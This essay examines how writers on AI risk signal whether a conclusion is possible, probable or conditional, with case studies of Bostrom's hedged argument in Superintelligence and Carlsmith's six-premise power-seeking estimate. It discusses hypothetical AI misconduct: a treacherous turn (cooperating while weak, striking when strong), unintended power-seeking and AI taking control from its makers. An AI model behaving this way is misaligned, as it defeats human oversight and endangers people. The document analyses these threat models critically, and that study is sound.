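# How writers on AI risk mark a conclusion as possible, probable or conditional

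## What it means for a conclusion to be possible, probable or conditional

Writers on AI risk ask whether advanced AI might do grave harm, including causing human extinction. Their conclusions vary widely in strength. One author argues only that a catastrophe involves no contradiction, another thinks it more likely than not, and a third thinks it would follow if someone built a particular kind of machine. The *modal strength* of a conclusion is how strongly the author asserts it, whether as coherent, possible, plausible, probable or certain.

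A single text often makes claims of different strengths. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) listed three: a "substantial chance" of human-level AI before 2100, what might well follow if "human-level AI is created", and a runaway growth in machine intelligence that "could destroy everything we value". The phrase "substantial chance" marks a *forecast*, a claim about how likely an outcome is in the actual world, usually by a stated date. The word "if" marks a *conditional claim*, that one thing follows, or is likely, if another holds, which leaves open whether the other does hold. The word "could" marks a *possibility claim*, that an outcome might occur, without specifying how likely it is. Summarizing the list as "AI will probably destroy everything we value this century" would be *overreading*, or taking a claim to be stronger than it is.

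### The ladder

The table takes one sentence, "an AI system takes control from its makers", from the weakest strength to the strongest.

| Rung | The sentence at that rung | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent | One can describe, without contradiction, an AI system that takes control from its makers. | A contradiction in the description |
| Physically possible | The laws of nature allow an AI system to take control from its makers. | A law of nature that forbids it |
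| Plausible | Given what people now know about computers and institutions, an AI system could take control from its makers. | A known obstacle that nobody can see a way round |
| Probable | An AI system will probably take control from its makers by 2050. | Good reason to put the chance below one half |
| Certain | An AI system will take control from its makers by 2050. | Any real chance that it will not |

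Philosophers distinguish kinds of possibility by their constraints. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Modality* defines a modal claim as one about how things could or must be given some constraints, such as the rules of logic or the laws of nature. A possibility claim that requires only consistency with logic is a *coherence claim*. A stronger claim also requires consistency with the laws of physics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* also counts technological limitations and practical obstacles among the things that make an outcome impossible, and a plausibility claim requires that the outcome be possible given those constraints too.

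In ordinary English, "could" and "might" can also express ignorance. Someone who has never looked it up may say that the thousandth digit of pi could be a 4. If it is some other digit, no coherent description of any world makes it a 4, but the speaker only meant that nothing she knows rules it out. Philosophers call this epistemic possibility. "An AI system could take control" may mean only that nothing the speaker knows rules it out, in which case the reader learns about the speaker's knowledge and very little about AI systems.

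Whatever is probable is also possible, but each move from a weaker claim to a stronger one needs a new argument. Mallozzi, Vaidya and Wallner, surveying how people come to know what is possible, describe "navigation" from one kind of possibility to another as a problem in its own right. One example is how anyone gets from "I can conceive of it without contradiction" to "it could really be so".

The distinction between "possible", "plausible" and "probable" comes from futures studies, although van der Helm (2006), in *Towards a clarification of probability, possibility and plausibility*, complained that practitioners often use the words interchangeably. Voros (2017), in *The Futures Cone, use and history*, treats them as nested classes. Possible futures "might" happen, given knowledge nobody has yet (his example is warp drive). Plausible futures "could" happen on the present understanding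 of physical laws and social processes. Probable futures are "likely to" happen, usually because current trends point that way. Voros treats all of these as judgements made at a given moment, so the same idea can change class, as the Moon landing did when it went from being considered preposterous to actually happening in 1969.

A judgment that something is implausible can therefore go out of date. In *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L*, a 2015 polemic, Floridi wrote that "True AI is not logically impossible but it is utterly implausible." His reason was that nobody then had any idea how to begin engineering it. The state of engineering can change without affecting his point about logic, so a later reader can keep that point but has to reassess whether true AI is implausible.

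### Strength, evidence and condition

The strength of a claim, the quality of the evidence for it and the conditions it depends on are separate matters, but writers often confuse them. Climate scientists have a procedure for separating them. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) gives Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) authors two scales. Likelihood is a probability, with "likely" meaning 66% to 100% and "very unlikely" meaning 0% to 10%. Confidence ranges from "very low" to "very high" and depends on how much good evidence there is and how far the experts agree. The note warns against interpreting confidence as a probability.

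Both scales are needed because the same probability can rest on strong or weak evidence. Someone who has watched a coin land ten thousand times has excellent evidence for giving heads a 50% chance. Asked whether an unfamiliar company will still exist in ten years, the same person may also say 50%, for lack of a better estimate. An afternoon's reading could move the company estimate to 90% but would not change the coin estimate. Mastrandrea and colleagues therefore tell authors not to use "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge.

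They also want authors to assess conditional findings separately from the findings they depend on, because an effect may be nearly certain given its cause while the cause is doubtful. The AI sentence can be separated into strength, support and condition in the same way. "An AI system will probably take control by 2050" states the strength of the claim. "The evidence is thin and specialists disagree" describes its support, and can be true whatever the strength. "If companies let such systems direct their own training" adds a condition, and a summary that omits it changes the claim.

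Readers may confuse likelihood with confidence even when a writer distinguishes them. *ICD 203*, a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, requires US intelligence analysts to explain both how likely an event is and how confident they are in the basis for that judgement. Researchers at National Intelligence University reported that senior officials' questions showed confusion when an assessment put likelihood and confidence in the same sentence.

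### Why a possibility has no odds

Suppose a bag holds ninety-nine marbles of unknown colours. Someone drops in a red one, shakes the bag and reaches inside. An onlooker who saw the red marble go in can be certain that the hand may come out with a red one. The chance of red is 1% if the other marbles are all blue and 100% if they are all red, and she has no idea what colours they are. She can, without contradiction, be sure that red is possible and quite unsure how probable it is.

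The bag example also shows why no possibility claim gives a probability by itself. "Red could come out" is true whether the chance of red is 1%, 100% or anything in between, so nobody can infer the chance from that claim. Estimating it requires a further premise, such as one about who filled the bag or what earlier draws produced.

When a writer assigns a probability by dividing the odds equally among the possibilities, the answer depends on how the writer lists them. If the list has two entries, that the AI system takes control or that it does not, the probability that it takes control is one half. If the list has three, that it takes control by force, by persuasion, or not at all, the probability is two thirds, though nothing about AI has changed. Equal shares are themselves a premise, and an author who relies on them needs to give the reader a reason for dividing the possibilities that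 way.

Sherman Kent, who worked on the US intelligence community's national estimates from the early 1950s, illustrates "possible" with a horse race in *Words of Estimative Probability*. It is possible that any of the ten horses at the gate will win, "even the one with three legs", though the odds against that one are overwhelming. Kent wanted analysts to use "possible" only for important matters on which they had no basis for odds, and never to add a modifier to it. He knew that people also use the word for low odds, below 40 or 30 or 20 percent, and, worse, that they then strengthen it with adjectives.

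In March 1951, an estimate that Kent had helped write called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". When the head of the State Department's planning staff asked what odds that meant, Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The man was jolted, because he and his colleagues had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members who had agreed on the wording what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 up to 80 to 20. So readers can underestimate the odds a phrase was meant to convey as well as overestimate them, and in this case the board members themselves had meant different odds.

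Kent's remedy was a table that attached numbers to words, in which "probable" means about 75%, give or take 12 points, and "almost certain" means about 93%. The table helps only readers who know the writer is using it. Kent would call an outcome with a 95% chance "almost certain", while a climate author may call it "likely". "Unlikely" means roughly a 25% chance in Kent's table but anything from zero to one third on the climate scale. Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called the poets, thought that attaching numbers gave language a bogus precision. Kent regretfully conceded to them that many readers are poets too and will not notice the care that went into choosing the word.

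### Credence and conditional probability

A *credence* is a person's degree of belief in a claim, given as a number from 0 to 1 or as a percentage. Two people with the same evidence may hold different credences without either having made an arithmetic mistake.

A conditional probability is the probability of one thing on the assumption that another holds. Imagine someone who pictures the coming decades as a hundred stories, all equally likely in her view. In 40 of them somebody builds an AI system able to run without its makers. In 10 of those 40 it takes control, and in the other 60 stories there is no such system and no takeover. Her credence in a takeover is 10 in 100, or 10%. Her conditional probability of a takeover, given that somebody builds the system, is 10 in 40, or 25%. With T for takeover and B for building the system:

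P(T given B) = P(T and B) / P(B) = 0.10 / 0.40 = 0.25

If the system has a 40% chance of being built, and a takeover has a 25% chance if it is, then the chance of a takeover is 10% (0.40 × 0.25 = 0.10). A second person who accepts the 25% but thinks the system has only a 4% chance of being built would put the chance of a takeover at 1%. Their forecasts differ tenfold even though they agree on the conditional probability, so if an author publishes only the 25%, readers can't tell which forecast she holds. The 25% is also different from the chance that the system was built given that a takeover happened, which is 100% in both cases. Confusing the two can easily cause needless alarm.

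*Mocking AI Panic* quotes a conditional conclusion from Alan Turing, the computing pioneer. He thought the prospect of machines outdoing people was "remote" but "not astronomically remote", and added: "If it comes at all it will almost certainly be within the next millennium." After that, he said, people would have to expect the machines to take control. His near-certainty is about when machines would outdo people, if they ever do. He called the prospect itself only "remote", which may mean unlikely or merely far off.

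An unconditional forecast is easier to prove wrong than a conditional one. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in the 1960s that it was "more probable than not" that people would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. The century ended without one. This single miss does not show that his credence was foolish, since events with a 55% probability fail to happen 45% of the time. But readers can check his forecast against the outcome, which they could not do if he had written only that people "could" build such a machine.

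Floridi thinks conditionals about AI are evasive. He agrees that we would be in deep trouble if a superintelligence appeared, but adds that we would be in even deeper trouble if the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse appeared. He is right that a true conditional gives no reason to expect its "if" part. But his comparison is persuasive only because everyone thinks the probability of the Horsemen appearing is about zero, and the two sides dispute whether superintelligence is that unlikely. Mastrandrea and colleagues recommend rating cause and effect separately when the consequences are grave and the effect is highly certain given the cause, even if certainty about the cause is low. That seems the better policy, provided the author does rate the cause.

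### When a possibility claim is enough

Some arguments don't require a probability. A writer can refute the claim that something cannot happen by giving one good case in which it could. Floridi describes disbelievers who think computers only manipulate symbols, so AI "does not and cannot exist". Someone answering them doesn't need to give a date or a percentage. The orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal, likewise counters the belief that a sufficiently intelligent machine would have to be good.

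A claim that something is possible answers a denial only if both concern the same kind of possibility. A coherent story answers someone who says the scenario is a contradiction in terms, but not someone who says that physics forbids it or that no one could get it past the engineers. Nor does a possibility claim answer opponents such as Floridi, who already accept that the scenario could happen but say it won't.

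Kent also saw a use for a bare "possible" as a warning when the stakes are high and the evidence supports no odds. It can prompt a reader to make contingency plans, unless too many trivial "possibles" have made him less alert to the word. Deciding how much to spend on those plans requires at least a rough assumption about likelihood, because otherwise even a very unlikely outcome would justify spending.

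### The devices

Writers on AI risk use these devices to tell readers which kind of claim they are making:

- Hedging words, such as "could", "may", "plausibly" and "probably".
- Premise decomposition: splitting a conclusion into steps, giving each a probability on the assumption that the earlier steps hold, and multiplying.
- An epistemic-status note: a short statement, usually at the top of a text, of how confident the author is and what kind of text it is.
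- A stated credence, including p(doom), the informal name for a person's credence that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe.
- A labelled scenario: a detailed story of one way events could go, which is not by itself a forecast that they will.
- A bare conditional: "if this, then that", with no probability for the "if".
- A refusal of numbers: the author declines to give odds, on purpose.

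## Hedging words in Bostrom's Superintelligence

The simplest way to mark the strength of a claim is with a word such as "might" or "probably". Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, relied on such words throughout *Superintelligence* (2014). He asked what would happen if people built a superintelligence, his term for a machine that surpasses human brains in general intelligence, and whether anyone could control it.

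In the preface, Bostrom apologises for the number of qualifiers, which range from "possibly" and "might" through "probably" to "almost certainly", and says he placed each one "carefully and deliberately". He also admits that many of the book's points are "probably wrong" and that he has likely overlooked considerations that invalidate some or all of his conclusions. He stands by the book because he thinks the alternative views are substantially worse, including the view that people can safely ignore superintelligence for now.

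Bostrom's admission in the preface that many of the book's points are probably wrong applies equally to every sentence, so it doesn't show readers which steps of an argument are shaky. Qualifiers such as "might" are more useful for that because each applies to a particular sentence. But Bostrom gives no odds for them in the preface, so readers have to guess whether "could well" means 20% or 60%.

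### Almost any goal

The book's best-known claim about what is possible is the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom (2012) had already named in *The Superintelligent Will*. It says that intelligence and final goals (the things an agent wants for their own sake) are "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". An agent with "more or less any level of intelligence" could therefore, "in principle", have almost any final goal.

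"More or less" allows for exceptions, and Bostrom lists some. A very unintelligent system might lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that could rewrite itself and urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He clarifies "in principle" in a footnote, where he says that almost any combination of goal and intelligence is "logically possible" but that it may still be hard in practice to give a superintelligence a particular goal.

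Bostrom also uses "intelligence" narrowly, to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pains as most people do, except for those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be a brilliant planner, which is all that Bostrom's thesis requires.

The orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and final goals are possible, not how common they are. An adult of almost any age can have grey hair, but most eighty-year-olds do. Intelligence and good goals could be correlated in the same way, with nearly every combination possible but some of them rare, and the thesis would still be true. Bostrom's wording in Superintelligence (2014) makes this easier to miss. In the summary that opens the chapter on motivation, he calls intelligence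 and final goals "independent variables", with some caveats. In statistics, independence is a much stronger claim, that knowing one variable gives no information about the other.

*General purpose intelligence*, a paper that defends a narrower version of the thesis, tries to show more than logical possibility. It argues first that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist in our universe, then that people who could build a human-level AI could give it any of a very broad range of goals, and finally that the same is true of any superintelligence they could build. If the argument works, it shows which goals engineers could give an AI they were able to build, but not which goals they will choose.

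### Paperclips

Bostrom illustrates what the thesis allows by imagining machines whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, calculate the digits of pi, or maximize the number of paperclips. In 2012 he wrote that one can "easily conceive" of such a machine, and in 2014 that there is "nothing paradoxical" about it. Both phrases mean only that the idea is coherent, so a reader can accept them without believing that any company will ever build a paperclip maximizer.

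Bostrom returns to the paperclip example in the chapter on catastrophe, as one way a superintelligence project could go fatally wrong. An AI that manages a factory has the final goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and it converts first the Earth and then large parts of the observable universe into paperclips. Bostrom tells this story in the present tense, without a "might". He hedges in the surrounding text, where he introduces "possible malignant failure modes" and writes that such a failure "can result" from goals that look harmless. The story also assumes that the AI already has a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning a lead so large that nobody can stop it. The example therefore makes a possibility claim, that such an AI can exist, and a conditional claim about what it would do if it had that much power.

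Bostrom then considers whether a more modest goal would help. An AI that wants only to make at least a million paperclips can never be completely certain that it has succeeded, since its perceptions or memories may be wrong, so it has a reason to go on making them. If it wants exactly a million, it has a reason to keep recounting them and to build ever more computing hardware to check its reasoning. He concludes only that people will find it much easier to believe they have a solution than to find one, not that the failure is unavoidable.

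### From "could" to "default"

In his eighth chapter, "Is the default outcome doom?", Bostrom moves from what is possible towards what to expect. He offers "the outlines of an argument for fearing" that existential catastrophe is "a plausible default outcome" of creating superintelligence. He uses "existential catastrophe" to mean the extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth, or the permanent and drastic loss of its potential. The table lists his hedge at each step of the argument and the kind of premise that would turn that step into a claim about likelihood.

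| Step | Bostrom's hedge | What a claim of likelihood would also need |
|---|---|---|
| The first superintelligence gains a decisive strategic advantage | "might" | Progress from human-level AI to superintelligence so quick that no rival catches up |
| It has a final goal unrelated to human welfare | "may", "absent a special effort" | Builders who choose such a goal, or who try to install a better one and fail |
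| It has reason to acquire resources without limit | "would likely", "in many situations" | Evidence that the systems people build will pursue goals in this open-ended way |
| Humanity quickly becomes extinct | "could easily" | A good chance that all the earlier steps hold together and that nobody stops the project in time |

A forecast would also need a probability that anyone builds a superintelligence. In the preface, Bostrom says only that this seems "somewhat likely" to happen this century. He expresses the likelihood of his premises in words, whereas the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith later put a number on each premise of a similar argument.

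In the second step, Bostrom infers from the orthogonality thesis that people "cannot blithely assume" that a superintelligence will share human values. This is not nearly enough reason to expect it to be unkind. He concludes that, without a special effort, the first superintelligence "may" have some random or simple goal. A few lines later, when he draws the steps together, he replaces "may" with "could easily".

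The thesis can't justify the stronger phrase, but Bostrom has a separate reason for it. He argues that it is far easier to write a program that counts digits of pi than one that measures human flourishing, and that a programmer in a hurry to get an AI working would choose the easy goal. This is a claim about engineering and engineers, so evidence can count for or against it. Bostrom also became more confident about the engineering part. In 2012 he called it "probably technically easier" to build a superintelligence that values only the digits of pi than one that values human welfare. By 2014 he called it "in fact technically a lot easier".

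The word "default" makes the claim conditional on nobody making a special effort to prevent catastrophe. Milk on a hot stove boils over by default, but somebody is usually watching, so most pans don't. Catastrophe could likewise be the default and still be improbable, if builders are likely to make that effort and it is likely to work. Bostrom acknowledges "loose ends" of this kind and takes them up in later chapters. "Plausible" weakens the claim further. But in everyday speech the default outcome is the one to expect, and a reader who understands "default" that way will read the claim as a forecast.

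### Whether Bostrom earned the step

Ben Goertzel, who builds AI systems and expected human-level AI within one or two decades, objected to the orthogonality thesis because of the words "in principle". He wrote in *Superintelligence* (2015), a review essay that shares the book's title, that the laws of thermodynamics in principle allow your head to reassemble itself into a three-headed robotic chicken with a passion for Chairman Mao, but that nobody spends much time worrying about this.

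Goertzel is right that "in principle" gives no odds, but the chicken example doesn't show that a superintelligence with a harmful goal is similarly unlikely. We know from thermodynamics that the chicken is extremely unlikely, but nobody has a comparable theory of which goals AI systems will end up with.

Goertzel's better argument is that people will design, teach and interact with their AI systems rather than pick them at random from all possible minds. Even if most possible minds would be indifferent to humans, this could make the systems' goals very unlike those of a random mind. He sets out the case for fear as a short argument whose middle premise is that it is "possible/highly probable" that the powerful AI systems people create will be indifferent to humans. He thinks reason supports "possible", and that Bostrom's allies often argued as if it supported "highly probable".

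Bostrom's point about easy goals is a partial answer, since it concerns what builders would do and not what a random mind would want. Goertzel replies that it fits only one approach to AI, in which programmers give the system an explicit goal or reward to maximize. He says a system might instead absorb complicated human values by dealing with people, though he admits it could still learn the wrong lessons. So the two disagree about how builders will make AI systems and what those systems will learn, and the orthogonality thesis has no bearing on either question.

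Bostrom writes that a "broad spectrum" of intelligent agents would be likely to seek such things as self-preservation and resources, because these are useful for a "wide range" of final goals. Goertzel asks whether that means 90% of agents, 1% or 0.01%, and says that nobody knows enough to give even a rough figure. He is right that this vagueness makes the claim hard to test. A useful hedge helps readers judge how much to believe, but "broad spectrum" could describe almost any share of agents.

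The same chapter describes a *treacherous turn*, in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and strikes once it is strong enough. Goertzel can't rule this out but sees no reason to think it especially likely, and he suggests experiments on less intelligent systems to learn when it happens. One clear case would show that a treacherous turn is possible, but estimating how often to expect one would take many trials, counting those in which nothing went wrong.

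Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reduce the standard argument to two premises and question whether both use "intelligence" in the same sense. The first premise is that AI may reach superintelligent levels, at which point humans lose control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They argue that the first requires "general intelligence" and the second only "instrumental intelligence", or skill in pursuing a given goal. If the word changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion does not follow. The difference matters because an agent with general intelligence might also ask whether its goal, such as making paperclips, is worth having, and abandon it.

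Bostrom could have answered with an argument from the book. He argues that planning skill is what lets an agent have a large effect on the world, so a paperclip maximizer could be extremely powerful without being fully rational. If planning skill is enough for humans to lose control, the instrumental meaning works for both premises. The remaining dispute is whether planning skill is enough.

This repair would make the argument valid but would not strengthen its conclusion. One of the two authors posted a version of it on the discussion forum LessWrong, in *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, which concluded that superintelligence is possible and that it "might" have a goal at odds with human existence. The phrase "existential risk" is less clear, because people call something a risk both when it could do harm and when it has an appreciable chance of doing harm.

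*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses people who use the orthogonality thesis of defending it as a theoretical possibility and then treating it as a reason to think hostile AI likely. The post calls this a "switcheroo" that exaggerates the chance of hostile AI. It calls the modest claim the "motte", meaning the position the thesis's defenders retreat to when challenged. But it grants that Bostrom's arguments are a reasonable reply to anyone who thinks AI is guaranteed to behave morally.

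That concession is also the best defence of Bostrom. In 2012 and again in 2014, he used the orthogonality thesis to argue that high intelligence does not imply good goals, and a claim about possibility is enough to support that. So the charge of a switch fails against the thesis as he states it. The charge is stronger against readers, and some of his allies, who cite orthogonality when asked why a hostile superintelligence is likely.

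### What readers took from the hedges

Goertzel, who had read the qualifiers closely, reported that Bostrom never states outright in the book that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, but that this "undertone" runs through large parts of it. His evidence includes the title of the eighth chapter, which is a question about whether doom is the default, though Bostrom's answer is roughly "maybe". Bostrom wrote no matching chapter on whether the default is utopia. In a passage on a very fast rise to superintelligence, Bostrom writes that "the game is already lost" before anyone notices, which assumes that the result will be bad.

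Goertzel's summary of Bostrom is stronger than anything in the argument of Bostrom's eighth chapter. Goertzel says Bostrom thinks superintelligence is "very likely" to lead to outcomes like human extermination unless "extremely particular conditions" hold, whereas Bostrom had written "could easily". Goertzel may have read too much into the text, or he may have guessed correctly at a belief that Bostrom held but chose not to assert. Either way, a careful and well-informed reader took Bostrom to be making a forecast despite the hedges.

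Some long accounts of the book kept its qualifications. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* said that true AI, "if it is realized", "might" pose a danger greater than any earlier technology. *Review of SuperIntelligence* finds a number of flaws in Bostrom's analysis, but its opening summary still uses "very likely", "probably", "quite possibly" and "might well", each for a different claim. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* (Betz, 2017), a formal reconstruction of the argument, kept "plausible default outcome" in the conclusion but made one premise stronger than the original. Bostrom wrote that the first superintelligence "might" obtain a decisive advantage, while in Betz's premise it "has" the means to bring any resources on Earth under its control.

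Shorter treatments were less reliable in keeping the book's hedges. In August 2014 Elon Musk recommended the book on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes", which is still a hedged claim. The Register (2015) reprinted the tweet, then described "prophecies" of doom from Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates, who feared that machine intelligence "would lead to" extinction or enslavement. Slate ran an excerpt under the headline "You Should Be Terrified of Superintelligent Machines", according to *Artificial Intelligence as an existential threat* (2014), a post on the community site MetaFilter. The excerpt was about how intelligence relates to goals, and Bostrom's main claim on that subject is about what is possible.

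Noema's headline *AI Could Doom The Human Race Within A Century, Oxford Professor Says* keeps the hedge "could" but adds a deadline, although the book's argument does not depend on predicting a date. Chen (2014), in *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*, opened with the words "When the world ends" and then said that our demise "may" come from a superintelligence whose goal is more paperclips. She did explain that Bostrom meant the example to correct the habit of picturing such machines as particularly clever human beings.

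Bostrom's hedges can be lost when his text is copied. In the book, the story that leads up to the treacherous turn begins "Consider the following scenario". A teaching copy of the passage, *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, omits that sentence and begins with AI systems growing more capable "over the coming years and decades", as though Bostrom were predicting the whole story. The copy also changes the last line, where people go "toward our doom" instead of boldly "into the whirling knives". Students who know only the copy also miss the preface.

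These examples are too few to measure how often readers missed the hedges, but they suggest that the hedges worked mainly for people who had the surrounding pages in front of them. Someone quoting the book can easily drop a "might", or repeat an excerpt or a memorable story like the paperclips without the warning in the preface.

Careful wording could not have satisfied every critic. In a review of the book, Wilson (2017) faulted Bostrom for projecting consequences from assumptions with "little evidence at their base", and changing "probably" to "possibly" would not supply that evidence. According to a Wikipedia article, *Nick Bostrom*, it frustrated him that reactions to the book typically fell into two camps. One called his recommendations alarmist because nobody could build a superintelligence, and the other called them futile because nobody could control one. Most of his qualifiers mark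 strengths between the first camp's view that the danger was impossible and the second's view that it was unavoidable.

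## Probabilities for each premise in Carlsmith's report

Bostrom wrote "might" and "could easily" without giving odds. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021), then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, broke a similar argument into six premises and multiplied his credences in them to get roughly a 5% chance that AI systems beyond human control will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He chose 2070 partly because he and many of his readers could expect to live long enough to see whether the premises came true.

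### The six premises

Carlsmith's argument is about APS systems, short for "advanced", "planning" and "strategically aware". Such a system beats the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, like scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. It makes and carries out plans using a model of the world that is good enough to represent what the system would gain from having power over people. Carlsmith worries that such systems will seek power in ways nobody intended because of problems with their objectives.

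| Premise (by 2070) | Credence, given the earlier premises | Running product | A reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build APS systems, and can afford to | 65% | 65% | AI may progress too slowly |
| 2. They have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | Collections of specialised systems may do the same jobs |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% | Testing may expose most of the problems in advance |
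| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | Smaller accidents may make people act first |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | People may still manage to contain the systems |
| 6. That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | The systems in charge might create a good future |

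Carlsmith's probabilities can be expressed as counts out of a thousand futures that seem equally likely to him. People can build APS systems by 2070 in 650 of these futures, and in 520 they also have strong incentives to do so. In 208 of those 520, safe systems are much harder to build than tempting unsafe ones. Unintended power-seeking then does a trillion dollars of damage in 135 futures and leaves humanity permanently powerless in 54 of them. This is an existential catastrophe in 51 futures, which gives Carlsmith's overall estimate of about 5%.

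Carlsmith gives the two least likely premises 40% each, so an author writing in Bostrom's manner could fairly have called all six "plausible". Readers might then have thought the conclusion about as plausible as the premises, but on Carlsmith's figures it is about one-eighth as likely as either of those two. They would also not have known how much his confidence varies between premises. He is nearly sure that a permanent loss of human power would be a catastrophe, but he thinks humanity would more likely than not avoid that loss, even after a trillion dollars of damage.

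The format also lets a reader change one probability and keep the rest. Carlsmith invites anyone with a different view of AI progress to change the probability of the first premise, and someone who is certain that people will be able to build APS systems by 2070 gets an overall probability of 7.9% instead of 5.1%. Other writers can also discuss the premises separately. An appendix to *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matches Carlsmith's premises to a different list of claims, with separate entries for misalignment and power-seeking.

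The 5% leaves out some ways that AI could end badly, such as people misusing AI systems that obey them. Even for power-seeking, Carlsmith calls the product a lower bound, since a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true. He says he would probably add "a percentage point or two" for such cases.

### How firmly Carlsmith held his numbers

Carlsmith called the 5% his "highly-unstable, subjective estimate" and wrote that readers should hold the numbers "very lightly". When he assigned low and high probabilities to the premises, the overall probability ranged from 1% or less to about 40%. To reach 40%, the six premises need to average about 86%. Even his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

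Carlsmith also had doubts about the whole exercise. The story felt to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he thought such visions of the future generally turn out wrong. He had discussed it mostly with friends and colleagues, who were far more worried about AI than most people. He tried to allow for both problems in his credences but admitted this was difficult. He published numbers anyway because he thought they would do more than a phrase like "significant risk" to communicate his best guess and help people disagree productively.

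Like the IPCC's confidence scale, the label "highly-unstable" describes how well supported the forecast is, and it means that another month of thought might change the 5%. Carlsmith didn't think his premises were precise enough for a prediction market, where traders need to agree on exactly what would settle a bet.

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%, but he gave no new figures for the premises. Raising either of the 40% premises to 80% would have doubled the original estimate, and so would smaller increases to several premises at once. Readers couldn't tell which premises had made him more worried, so the note lost the main advantage of giving a probability for each one.

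His later statements moved further from it. In November 2025, as he left to join the AI company Anthropic, Carlsmith (2025) wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that the technology such companies were building had a "significant (read: double-digit) probability" of destroying humanity's entire future. The words in brackets put a number on "significant", as Kent's table did for a whole vocabulary, but they permit anything from 10% to 99%. He also gave no date by which this might happen and no list of premises, so it isn't clear how far the statement differs from his 2022 estimate.

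Labels of this kind are easy to lose in a summary. *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, a condensed version of the report for forum readers, opens by saying that Carlsmith put the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2070 at "roughly 5%" and later raised it to more than 10%. Both figures are right, but the opening omits the words "subjective" and "unstable", and the estimate seems to cover any existential catastrophe that AI might cause, not just the particular kind he described.

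### Where reviewers disagreed

Several people reviewed the report by assigning their own probabilities to the same six premises. According to *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, the highest overall estimate was about a million times the lowest. Laying out the steps evidently doesn't make people agree, but it does show where they disagree.

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was among the most pessimistic. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he mainly used a three-premise version from Carlsmith's appendix. The premises are that people can build APS systems, that alignment is much harder than the alternative, and that the deployed systems bring about a catastrophe. Carlsmith gave these probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to about 5%. Soares gave 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to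 about 77%.

The first premise accounts for little of that gap. Soares's figure for it is only 1.3 times Carlsmith's, while his figure for alignment is 2.7 times as high and his figure for the last step nearly five times. Both explained their views on the last step. Soares thought an AI system able to do a trillion dollars of damage would probably be able to kill everyone, so there would rarely be a warning first. He also expected governments to waste any warning they did get, as he thought they had with the coronavirus pandemic. Carlsmith found the pandemic example fairly compelling, but he replied that an AI system that killed 50 million people would set off an extreme worldwide backlash. He also said he had been thinking about revising the fifth premise, because that much damage might lead to a complete loss of human power more often than he had allowed.

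The forecaster Eli Lifland estimated the overall probability at 30% in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He agreed with Carlsmith on the first and last premises and gave higher probabilities for the four between them. He doubled the probability of the fifth and raised the other three by less than a factor of two. Together, these changes make his overall probability six times Carlsmith's.

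Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later put the premises to superforecasters, people with an unusually good record at predicting world events and no particular attachment to the subject. Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith's employer, funded the project. The superforecasters made their first estimates alone, then questioned one another on a shared platform, and could revise their answers one last time in May 2023. Carlsmith (2023) published the medians in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. The table compares them with the other six-premise estimates, including an off-the-cuff one by Soares.

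| Premise | Carlsmith | Lifland | Soares | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasible by 2070 | 65% | 65% | 85% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 90% | 100% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment much harder | 40% | 75% | 90% | 58% |
| 4. Trillion-dollar failures | 65% | 90% | 95% | 25% |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 40% | 80% | 95% | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 100% | 40% |
| Product | 5% | 30% | 69% | 0.2% |

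The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith on the first three premises, although their total was lower than his. Their figures for those premises multiply to 42%, against his 21%. With his figures for the last three premises, their total would have been about 10%, twice his. Their total was lower because of those last three premises, which concern what happens after people deploy dangerous systems and multiply to about 0.5% on their figures and 25% on his.

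Some of that difference comes from whether a permanent loss of human power would be an existential catastrophe, which Carlsmith considers largely a question of ethics. The superforecasters gave this only a 40% chance. Skill at predicting elections or wars doesn't obviously help answer the question, and Carlsmith was less inclined to defer to them on it.

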